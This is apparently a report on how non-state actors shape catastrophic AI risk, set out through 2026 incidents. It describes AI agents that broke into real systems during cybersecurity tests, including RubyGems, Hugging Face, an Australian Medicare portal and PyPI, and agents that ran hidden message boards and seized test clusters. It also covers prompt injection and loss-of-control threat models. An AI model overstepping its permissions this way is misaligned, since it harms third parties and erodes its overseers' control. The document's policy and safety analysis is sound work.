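# The role of non-state actors in governing catastrophic risks from autonomous AI

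## What counts as a non-state actor, an autonomous AI system and a catastrophic risk

Autonomous AI systems choose and carry out a series of actions without a person approving each one. Private companies build and run most of the capable ones, and small groups or single people can use many of them at little cost. The governance of catastrophic risk from these systems therefore concerns companies, researchers, criminals and hobbyists as well as governments. Governance here means the rules, pledges, checks and institutions that steer how people build and use the systems. The field takes its terms from law, arms control and computer science, and several of the basic ones have different meanings in different disciplines.

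### Non-state actors

A non-state actor is a company, group or person that does not act as part of a state's government, armed forces or other official bodies. A company that sells to a ministry or answers to a regulator is still a non-state actor. The term covers banks, charities, trade unions and technology firms as well as the militias and terrorists it often brings to mind. Most non-state actors in AI have no hostile purpose.

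*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004), which requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands, contains a well-known legal definition of a non-state actor. It is a person or body that engages in activities covered by the resolution without "the lawful authority of any State". The definition is broader than "terrorist", as the UN's *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* points out, and it depends on the activity as much as on the actor. A chemical plant may have lawful authority when it supplies its government but lack it when a manager sells the same product to a smuggler. For AI, a test of lawful authority could leave out too much, because a company with a state licence or contract might fall outside the definition even though it decides for itself what to build and release.

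Some labels for non-state actors describe what they do with AI. A developer trains an AI model or decides how to release it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the scientific evidence, uses "developer" more loosely, for any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI, and calls those who build on other people's models "downstream" developers. The narrower sense is useful because it identifies who can choose whether to keep a model on company servers or publish it as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. An operator runs an AI system and sets its task, tools and permissions. An infrastructure company supplies what AI systems need to run or spread, such as chips, cloud computing, model hosting or satellite links.

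Other labels describe who the actor is. Armed groups use or threaten violence for their ends, criminal groups break the law for gain, and individuals act alone. None of them has to train a model to use one. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by members of an unofficial US–Chinese dialogue, Kyle Chan says access to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) costs several hundred dollars. A gang or a hospital that pays for access becomes an operator.

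Many non-state actors can be involved in building, distributing and using a single AI system. AI agents built with the software OpenClaw became popular in 2026, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) links them to security concerns. Suppose a company in one country trains a model and publishes its parameters, and a hosting firm in a second country distributes the files. A volunteer programmer writes software that lets the model read email, open web pages and run code. An accountancy practice in a third country installs the result on a rented cloud server and gives it the passwords to its clients' accounts. A criminal then steals the clients' money by sending the practice an email with hidden instructions, which the agent follows. This case involves a developer, two infrastructure companies, an individual programmer, an operator and a criminal, all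 of them non-state actors. The developer could have prevented or limited the theft by training the model to resist planted instructions, the programmer by requiring a person's approval for payments, and the accountants by withholding the passwords.

### Software agents and weapons

"Autonomous AI" can refer to an AI agent or an autonomous weapon. An AI agent acts through software, for example by running code or using websites. Bengio and colleagues describe agents as systems that use tools and pursue goals with little or no human oversight. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Both may contain the same kind of model. Whether a model is autonomous depends on how people set it up. A model that answers questions in a chat window has no effect outside the chat until a person acts on its reply, but it becomes an agent once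 an operator connects it to tools and lets it act on its own.

Computer scientists and AI companies have produced most of the writing on agents, and they focus on reliability, misuse and whether people can keep control. The debate on weapons is mainly among diplomats, soldiers and lawyers, who argue about human control over the use of force and about the laws of war. States also negotiate on the two subjects separately. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI limits both to the non-military domain. The Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* leaves out civilian AI. Weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Its members failed in November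 2026 to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. They instead asked government experts to draft a text in 2027 and 2028, without deciding its legal force, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

This division depends on a system's purpose, which a non-state actor can change after buying the system. Chan lists several dangers, including small, cheap drones that private groups could use to find, track and strike targets autonomously. A group that built one from a commercial aircraft and a civilian vision model would have made a weapon from parts that the civilian discussions treat as ordinary products.

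### Catastrophic risk

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm so large that ordinary emergency response cannot contain it, such as mass deaths or the collapse of vital services. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, gives the clearest example of measuring harm against the capacity to respond. Its scale has four steps. An emergency calls for local crisis management, and a disaster calls for regional crisis management. A catastrophe requires the highest levels of state response, and its effects are at first "unmanageable or mismanaged", with large-scale losses of life or economic vitality. An existential event would overwhelm every state's ability to respond and end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

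The institute's examples of possible AI catastrophes are faster production of biological weapons, a financial meltdown caused by AI trading, and an accidental exchange of fire through automated command systems. It argues that when people use "catastrophic" and "existential" as synonyms, the dispute over extinction distracts officials from these nearer and less speculative dangers. *The Weaponization of Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on Global Risk* (Rickli and Vllasi, 2025) also separates catastrophic from existential risks.

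Under a definition that rests on the capacity to respond, the same event can rank differently in different places. A week-long power grid failure might be a disaster in a large, rich country and a catastrophe in a small, poor one. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Brookings collection, observes that many developing countries are more exposed to cybercrime and weak infrastructure, and less able to enforce rules, so even a small malicious group could cause disruption out of proportion to its size. The word "mismanaged" in the definition also means that a clumsy government can turn a containable harm into a catastrophe, whatever the AI system did.

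### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse occurs when someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. An accident is unintended harm caused by a fault in the system or in the organisation around it. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operator's wishes and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. For example, if an agent wipes a hospital's records through an error and a technician can switch it off, that is an accident. If the agent keeps running from copies on other machines that nobody can find, that is a loss of control.

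*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists four sources of danger: malicious use, organisational accidents, "rogue" AI systems, and an AI race in which competition pushes companies and armed forces to deploy unsafe systems. Unlike the other three, the race causes harm indirectly, because competitors shorten testing and weaken safeguards, which makes misuse, accidents and loss of control more likely.

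Loss of control is the most disputed of the three categories. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for severe cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. They exclude "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their oversight weakens. A severe case would require a system that can undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could not yet operate independently for long enough to cause loss of control. That judgement came before a series of incidents with agents later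 in the year, including a cyberattack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face that was related to OpenAI's agents. A September column in Jewish World Review described the attack as a warning shot.

An AI system needs an opportunity to cause harm, and actors other than the developer help determine whether it gets one. Bengio and colleagues break the setting down into how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing could in principle create new computing resources or copy a model to an outside server, which a customer-service chatbot could not. Through training, the developer determines much of what a model can do and tends to do, while operators and infrastructure companies determine most of the rest.

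A single event can fall into more than one category. A careless laboratory may let thieves steal a model, in which case an accident leads to misuse. Misuse can also lead to loss of control if someone, out of malice or a belief that AI systems should be free, orders an agent to escape human control. The categories are still worth separating because they need different remedies. Vetting customers guards against misuse, for example, but does little to prevent an honest operator's mistakes, which call for measures such as better staff training.

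### When a harm affects international security

A serious harm becomes a matter of international security when it crosses a border, damages a state's vital systems, or could be mistaken by a government for another state's attack. This definition is limited to serious harms because minor ones, such as fraudulent emails, constantly cross borders without becoming a concern for foreign ministries.

Disease is the clearest example of a harm that crosses borders. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the omicron variant of COVID-19 had infected about half of Europe some 100 days after its detection, and an engineered pathogen from a private laboratory would cross borders just as easily. Vital systems are those a society depends on to function, such as energy, food, transport and public administration. Chan gives the example of an AI-assisted attack on a large utility or bank that defenders struggle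 to stop and that destabilises the country's power supply or finances. Such an attack weakens the state even if the attacker lives in the same city as the victim.

In cases of mistaken identity, the original harm may be modest, and the danger lies in retaliation against the wrong government. Chan describes a non-state actor who attacks one country and disguises the attack as another country's. An accident could also lead to such retaliation if investigators mistook a runaway agent for a foreign intelligence operation. Attribution, or finding out who carried out an act, is slow and uncertain in cyberspace, while political pressure to respond can build within hours.

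### Where the line between state and non-state blurs

Governments make it harder to identify non-state actors. They hire contractors to do work that soldiers or spies once did. They shelter, pay or tip off hackers they don't officially employ, and some have set up militias. A government may also direct a nominally private firm through ownership, law or private requests to its managers. The firm may make most decisions for commercial reasons and a few on government instruction, and outsiders can seldom tell which are which.

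Qi's objection in the Brookings collection goes further than these familiar cases. Qi argues that state and non-state domains are not insulated from each other, because AI develops in networks where models, data, skilled people, cloud services and open-source tools move across borders and between institutions. Companies, research communities, platforms and single developers often operate where state regulation meets non-state use. On this view, it is a mistake to expect agreements between governments to cover everything that matters. Rickli and Vllasi likewise find state-centred security frameworks inadequate once private actors can obtain powerful technologies.

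The distinction survives this criticism in a weaker form, since it works better as a description of particular conduct than as a permanent label for an organisation. A company acts privately when it picks its own release date, but it may act for a state when officials direct one of its operations. International law has its own rules, also called attribution, for deciding when the state is responsible for such conduct.

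### The contrast with nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons began in government programmes, and states have held the main capability ever since. Zheng Lefeng, also writing in the Brookings collection, explains how a system that dealt mainly with governments kept the bomb from private groups. Strict controls on materials and technology made it hard to acquire. Export controls and security conventions obliged each government to police the institutions, firms and people on its territory. The major powers also agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. The Security Council adopted its resolution on non-state actors in 2004, nearly six decades after the first nuclear weapons, to close a peripheral gap in a system that states already ran.

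AI has no such starting point. Zheng notes that it has low barriers to entry, that the same technology can be used for civilian and harmful purposes, and that models, computing power and data are spread across commercial sectors, often beyond effective state oversight. In the same collection, Michael O'Hanlon adds that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive physical footprint that made weapons easier to count.

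The contrast is stronger for the use of AI than for its creation. As Chan points out, American and Chinese laboratories build the vast majority of the leading models, and the most powerful clusters of AI computers are in those two countries. Creating advanced AI therefore still depends heavily on a small number of places, much as uranium enrichment did. But companies own most of these laboratories and clusters, so a government that wants to restrain the technology has to work through them.

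### Sources of risk and governors of it

Non-state actors are sources of risk when they attack, make mistakes or release something that others use to cause harm. They also help to govern the risk by setting limits on their own models, testing other people's models, pooling warnings or giving governments technical advice. Qi compares this second role with public health, where laboratories, professional networks, companies and international organisations help national authorities to detect outbreaks early. As an example from diplomacy, Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) reports that the university centre and the Brookings Institution had held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security between 2019 and June 2026. The Chinese and American leaders agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI only in May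 2026, after an attempt in 2024 had produced little.

The same company often has both roles. When a criminal misuses a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer has supplied the means and may also have records of what the criminal did.

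## How AI developers' decisions and accidents affect other countries

An AI developer can harm people in other countries even if no criminal misuses its models. Its tests can go wrong, and its decisions to release a model, withhold it or supply it to an army change what others can do abroad. A few people inside the company make these decisions, and the people affected abroad usually learn of them afterwards.

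### Accidents in testing

Developers test a model before release to find out what it can do, including whether it can break into computers. They often turn off the safeguards in customers' versions, since those would hide the model's full ability, and rely instead on a sandbox, an isolated computer that should limit what the agent can reach outside. During training runs and tests in 2026, agents from several companies got into real systems whose owners had no part in the work.

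On 11 and 12 May, AI agents submitted more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, the service from which programmers download software for the Ruby language, and RubyGems closed new registrations for four days, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*. The packages gathered public meeting calendars and agendas from the websites of London councils. The agents also tried to steal the keys that let programs act on behalf of RubyGems users. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, used circumstantial evidence to trace the episode to OpenAI, such as hundreds of packages with "oai" in their names, but could not tell whether the theft had succeeded. After they published on 11 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved and described the tasks as benign. Looking up council agendas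 is benign, but the agents' activity left programmers everywhere unable to open RubyGems accounts while registrations were closed.

RubyGems had apparently heard nothing from OpenAI before the researchers came forward. If so, Willison (2026) argues in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs or it knew and chose not to tell the victim, and both explanations are bad. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had also stayed silent for weeks about agents that took over a German wiki and used it as a message board, and confirmed the case only after Reuters had reported it.

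In late September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still called the July attack on Hugging Face the company's most severe event. The agents that carried it out were trying to solve a set of hacking exercises and searched Hugging Face for the answers. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Hugging Face's timeline, which lists about 17,600 actions over five days. Most of them failed, and Fortune (2026) quotes one observer's finding that the agent issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. The intrusion was still serious. OpenAI's technical report lists 41 production machines on which agents ran code, including at least one that they controlled completely. They also obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

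Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the police. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an autonomous attacker running on an unknown model. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and publicly acknowledged responsibility on 21 July. Until OpenAI told it, Hugging Face knew that a capable autonomous attacker had entered its systems but did not know whose it was. A government that was attacked and knew no more than this could blame the wrong state.

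OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and accessing the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents disabled an internal service on 4 July. The company repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later.

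#### Government systems

Agents from the same company also entered government systems. On 19 June, one assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent took public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency, Services Australia, until 10 September. It used an address meant for tips from the public, and staff found the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach about a week after that.

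*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed by the late notice. It adds that three other government systems may have been compromised. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review. A private company's routine research task thus strengthened the case for the AI safety law that Australia plans for 2027, even though the exposed data seem not to have been very sensitive.

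In the United States, the agents mostly collected public information by improper means. OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that the agents had taken data from the Census Bureau and from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that the company found no use of the SEC's credentials or changes to the SEC's systems. Elliott and Huo (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*, describe the access as unauthorised and report that the agencies said no private data was exposed.

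In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, outside researchers Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) also counted over 200,000 requests to a U.S. Department of Education website on 17 June, including a crude, unsuccessful hacking attempt. The agents seem to have been answering a single quiz-like question about school counsellors and bullying in four states. Similar attempts on Canada's national library and archives also failed, but the researchers do not confidently attribute those to OpenAI. In both cases the requests went through a public web archive in Portugal, so an official relying only on the server's logs could have looked for the culprit in the wrong country.

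#### Anthropic, Meta and a shared supplier

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched its own records after OpenAI's July disclosure. Among 141,006 test runs it found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) sets them out:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target of the exercise, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
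- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public store of Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to go further.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

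In August, Anthropic staff found a fourth case, from January 2026, while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluator that is due to investigate all four. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The two victims it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

Meta made a similar admission on 5 August, the third by a company in recent weeks according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports that the model had exploited a security flaw in another firm's service. Meta blamed a mistake by its evaluation partner, according to Moon (2026) in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*. One outside partner had also built all the exercises in Anthropic's four cases. A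 handful of specialist firms set tests for many developers, so one firm's network error can give several companies' agents access to the open internet.

#### How long the victims waited

| Affected organisation | Intrusion or attempt | Who identified the source to it, and when | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | 11 May | Outside researchers, by 11 September | About four months |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | Outside researchers, 25 September | 100 days |
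| Services Australia | 19 June | OpenAI, 10 September | 83 days |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | OpenAI, 20 July | 9 days |
| Organisations in Anthropic's first three cases | April at the earliest | Anthropic, 27 July | Up to about four months |

RubyGems announced the attack on the day it closed registrations, so a developer may fail to recognise its own agents even after the victim has publicised an attack. The list of known cases also depends on which developers searched and how thoroughly. Anthropic missed its January incident the first time it searched, and a developer that has announced nothing may just have searched less thoroughly.

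None of these cases came near a catastrophe. Nobody died and no vital service stopped. OpenAI nevertheless calls the July attack a "warning shot". By 19 July the agents had also taken over part of the equipment on which OpenAI ran its tests, gaining full administrator access to a cluster of its research computers. This supports the phrase better than the damage at Hugging Face does. OpenAI could still halt the agents when it noticed, so the episode fell short of a severe loss of control.

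#### What could have stopped the accidents

Developers had the best chance of preventing these accidents, often with tools they already had. OpenAI was monitoring the written reasoning of many models in training, but not in the tests that went wrong. It calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partner could have checked every route to the internet before the exercises began and watched the logs in real time.

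Isolation solves only part of the problem, because many useful agents need the internet. Anthropic at first attributed its three cases mainly to faulty test setups, because it had told the models that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew much of that explanation. When its researchers reran the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes an incident that no sandbox could have prevented, because the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test. The model took unauthorised actions online.

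People outside the developer had weaker defences. PyPI's automatic checks removed the harmful package after about an hour, and RubyGems limited the flood by closing to everyone. These measures reduce the damage from one incident, but they leave the agents running, and the next target may not have them. OpenAI's new safeguards have not ended the problem either. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) notes that the company admitted to another intrusion on 20 September.

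### Release and access

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can close an abuser's account, tighten the filters or withdraw the model. It loses all three options once it publishes the model's parameters. A hosting company may delete the official files, but it cannot reach copies on private machines, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards with further training. A dangerous open-weight release can therefore be stopped reliably only before it happens. Publication affects every country at once, including those whose governments would have refused permission if asked.

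Open release also helps defenders, and Hugging Face's experience in July is good evidence of this. Its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from an attack that resulted from an American developer's accident. They first tried leading paid models, but the providers' filters, including an American developer's, blocked the work because the material contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, which a Chinese developer had released as an open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days, without sending the stolen credentials in the data to an outside provider.

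Hugging Face warns against treating this as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an emergency occurs. However, a model good enough to investigate an attack may also be good enough to help carry one out. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. Whoever publishes such a model will simultaneously equip security teams in poor countries and the criminals who target those countries.

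In April 2026, Anthropic began Glasswing, a programme that gave selected technology companies and maintainers of important software access to a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic withheld the model from the public so that defenders could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had comparable tools. Users in other countries benefit without being members, since a repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs the update.

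The benefit of finding flaws depends on fixing them. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the security firm VulnCheck had critically reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Finding a flaw is now quicker than fixing it, and much of the fixing falls to people outside Anthropic. When a private company picks the members, it also decides which countries' banks, hospitals and software firms see the warnings first, and an excluded government has no right of appeal. That government may reasonably suspect that the company's home government will learn of weaknesses in the excluded country's systems first.

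Restricted access also protects only until another developer releases a similar model or someone steals the parameters. That may be long enough for flaws that maintainers can repair within months, but it is much less useful against dangers that no software update can remove, such as help with making a pathogen.

Unreleased models can also have effects outside the laboratory. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Rules that apply only once a product reaches the market would not have covered it.

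### Delay

Developers can also slow down. After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its makers intend. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

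Anthropic's delay came at an earlier stage of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while it improved security and alignment. Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Until it takes place, the more capable model does not exist, so nobody can steal it or lose control of it, whereas a company that shelves a finished model to keep a known fault away from customers may still run that model internally.

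Other countries gain little time from one company's restraint. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI timelines, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about a twentieth of its length. A small effect is to be expected because rivals continue to train, Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research, and some of the lost time can be made up later. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain inputs, so its rough size is more reliable than the exact number of days. It also measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent another escape like those of the spring, people abroad benefit even if that date hardly changes.

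The company's managers make the decision to pause and can reverse it. A foreign government that wants a longer pause has no say, and one that fears falling behind may see the pause as a chance to catch up.

### Military supply

When a developer sells to its own country's armed forces, the sale may affect people in another country who are not its customers. The contract then becomes a small part of arms policy because it states which uses the developer permits. The developer can write limits into the contract, build them into the model, or refuse the sale.

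In 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed over limits on the department's use of Claude. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a February statement that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to power such weapons. The department responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatens a firm's business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued in March. OpenAI, meanwhile, reached its own agreement with the department.

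Both sides had a serious argument. Officials who answer to an elected government can object that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations an army may carry out. A developer can answer that it knows its product's failure rate better than the buyer does, and that "lawful" is a weak limit where the law on autonomous weapons is unsettled. A refusal protects people abroad only if no competitor with equally good models takes the contract on looser terms. Görgen reports that relations between Anthropic and the White House were cordial enough by late September for Amodei to dine alone with President Trump, but this does not settle the terms on which an army may use a model.

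### Who decides inside the company

Anthropic has an unusual structure for making such decisions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own company stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company they own, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, according to Fortune's October 2026 account of Anthropic's filing to go public. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

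This arrangement stops outside investors from overruling the company, whether it chooses a costly delay or makes a reckless decision. Preventing a reckless decision therefore depends largely on the trustees' willingness to replace directors who side with the founders in a dispute over safety. Neither the trustees nor the founders have a duty to the public in Australia or Canada unless some country's law imposes one.

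Formal control only partly explains what happens. In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, on-call staff at OpenAI made the decisive judgement that a test could continue. They were working under priorities that others had set. Months earlier, employees had warned management that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during testing, and were told that the tests must move quickly to meet the release schedule. This account comes from a New York Times report that Görgen summarises. The report also says that employees held OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responsible for day-to-day security decisions.

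For the most severe alerts, OpenAI has since decided that staff on duty should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Previously, someone had to make the case for stopping, which could be hard late at night with a release date approaching. The new rule will work only if managers accept that some pauses will turn out to be unnecessary.

### Whether developers can slow down

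AI developers often answer criticism of their pace by arguing that a company that pauses alone would lose customers and staff to less careful rivals, who would build the same technology anyway. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, rejected this argument before the Security Council in September. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, and he blamed the companies' own choices. He said the companies had told the public they would slow down if they could, and that they can.

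Events in 2026 support Bengio's view of what a single company can do. OpenAI stopped training runs and shelved a nearly finished model, and Anthropic postponed its next one, though no law required these steps. Both companies went on to release or announce further models, so a developer can evidently survive a pause of weeks. No leading developer has tried pausing for a year, which would be a harder test.

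Competition is also a poor excuse for the failures that led to the summer's incidents. Extending an existing monitor to one more set of tests, or confirming that a test machine is offline, takes far less time than training a frontier model. OpenAI says its later repairs were expensive and delayed its research considerably, but that was partly because it had left the work until after an attack. If the employees' account is right, managers felt competitive pressure through a release date they had set themselves.

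The companies' argument is stronger when it concerns the field as a whole. If a six-week delay by one leading developer postpones the danger by two or three days, no single firm can give the world much more time to prepare. Several firms acting together could, if each could verify that the others had stopped, and Anthropic says it supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to the pace of development. Bengio's charge then applies to the group, whose members have so far chosen to compete on speed but could choose to negotiate. Each firm can still refuse to go first. That may be understandable when a company has investors to satisfy, but identifiable people still make the decision, and governments can change their incentives.

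## What operators, infrastructure companies, armed groups and individuals can do

After a developer releases a model, operators, infrastructure companies, armed groups and individuals decide much of what happens with it. A few could do harm abroad with a single decision, but most would still need materials, skill or money that a model cannot supply.

### Operators

An operator makes a model hazardous mainly by connecting it to systems it can act through. Suppose a shipping company uses a model to summarise customs documents. While the model can only read files and write summaries, its worst mistake is a wrong summary. If the company lets the same model send email, a mistake can leak a client's data, and if it lets the model change bookings, a mistake can leave medicines on the wrong continent.

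Outsiders can exploit those permissions by planting hidden instructions, a method called prompt injection. In a column for the Korean news site iNews24, the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) advises companies to set separate permissions for looking up data and changing it, and for drafting messages and sending them. Lee also warns against relying on a written instruction to ignore outside orders. A technical block on sending data to unknown addresses still works after a prompt injection succeeds.

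An ordinary company can cause harm on an international scale if people in many countries depend on it, as they do on a payment network or a large port. Small companies can do so collectively. If ten thousand of them run the same agent software with the same default permissions, an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against all of them.

#### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of the company's own AI tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) gives the timeline from Binance's incident report. The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that manages the exchange's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. According to *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026), the engineer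 had clicked on a malicious advertisement while trying to install an AI coding tool. Binance found the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets.

In September one of them posed as a project director and offered another engineer, who was looking for a new job, a series of interviews that ended with a coding test containing malware. On 20 October the attackers used this engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves withdrawals. Within four minutes they drained 233 million units of the currency XRP from five internet-connected wallets, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

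*FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that the FBI blamed North Korea for the theft and linked it to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking campaign. North Korea denies responsibility. If the FBI is right, the attackers worked for a state, and Binance was the non-state actor whose choices about its own systems let the theft grow so large.

Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element in the case was the victim's AI, rather than the attacker's. The other steps included a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an over-broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Lee, however, thought it very likely that the attackers had used AI hacking tools, because Binance was such a hard target. But Lee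 was writing the day before Binance published its report, and AI hacking tools aren't needed to explain anything in the timeline.

The hijacked tool accounts for only part of the loss. It helped the attackers get from one computer to others, but the amount they could take depended on how much the withdrawal service would release to someone with stolen credentials. Segal recommends that engineers run unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine and that employers promise not to punish anyone who reports an infection picked up while job hunting.

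Smaller operators may have nobody to consider these risks. A town's water utility, for example, may run the same agents as a global exchange but have no full-time security specialist. Small and medium-sized AI firms commonly told Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in discussions for *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, that harmful uses of civilian products were rarely a top priority and that they felt far less equipped than the major AI companies to deal with them.

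### Infrastructure companies

An infrastructure company often knows little about what a particular AI system is doing, but it may be able to stop it.

| Supplier | What it can refuse or cut off | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | New chips, and so the growth of a buyer's computing power | Chips already sold, resold or smuggled |
| Cloud providers | An account and everything running on it | Models on the customer's own machines |
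| Model hosts | The official download of a model or tool | Copies that people have already made |
| Satellite operators | Connections in a chosen area or from a chosen terminal | Systems that work without a link |

Chip makers have the most influence over who can train a frontier model, because training takes many thousands of specialised chips. They have much less influence over a gang that wants to run an existing model on a few rented machines. Cloud providers are better placed in an emergency, because they can suspend an account in minutes and their billing records show who rented the machine an attack came from. They see less of what a customer's software does, because customers encrypt their data and privacy rules restrict inspection.

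A few large infrastructure companies serve customers in most countries, so a decision at one head office can take effect abroad faster than a court order. Mistaken decisions take effect just as fast. If hackers take over a hospital's cloud account and use it to attack others, a provider that suspends the account stops the attack but may also disconnect the hospital.

#### Customer checks and their gaps

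A customer check establishes who is buying a service, where they are and sometimes what they want it for. The law has long required banks to make these checks. AI and cloud companies often ask ordinary customers for little more than an email address, a phone number and a payment card.

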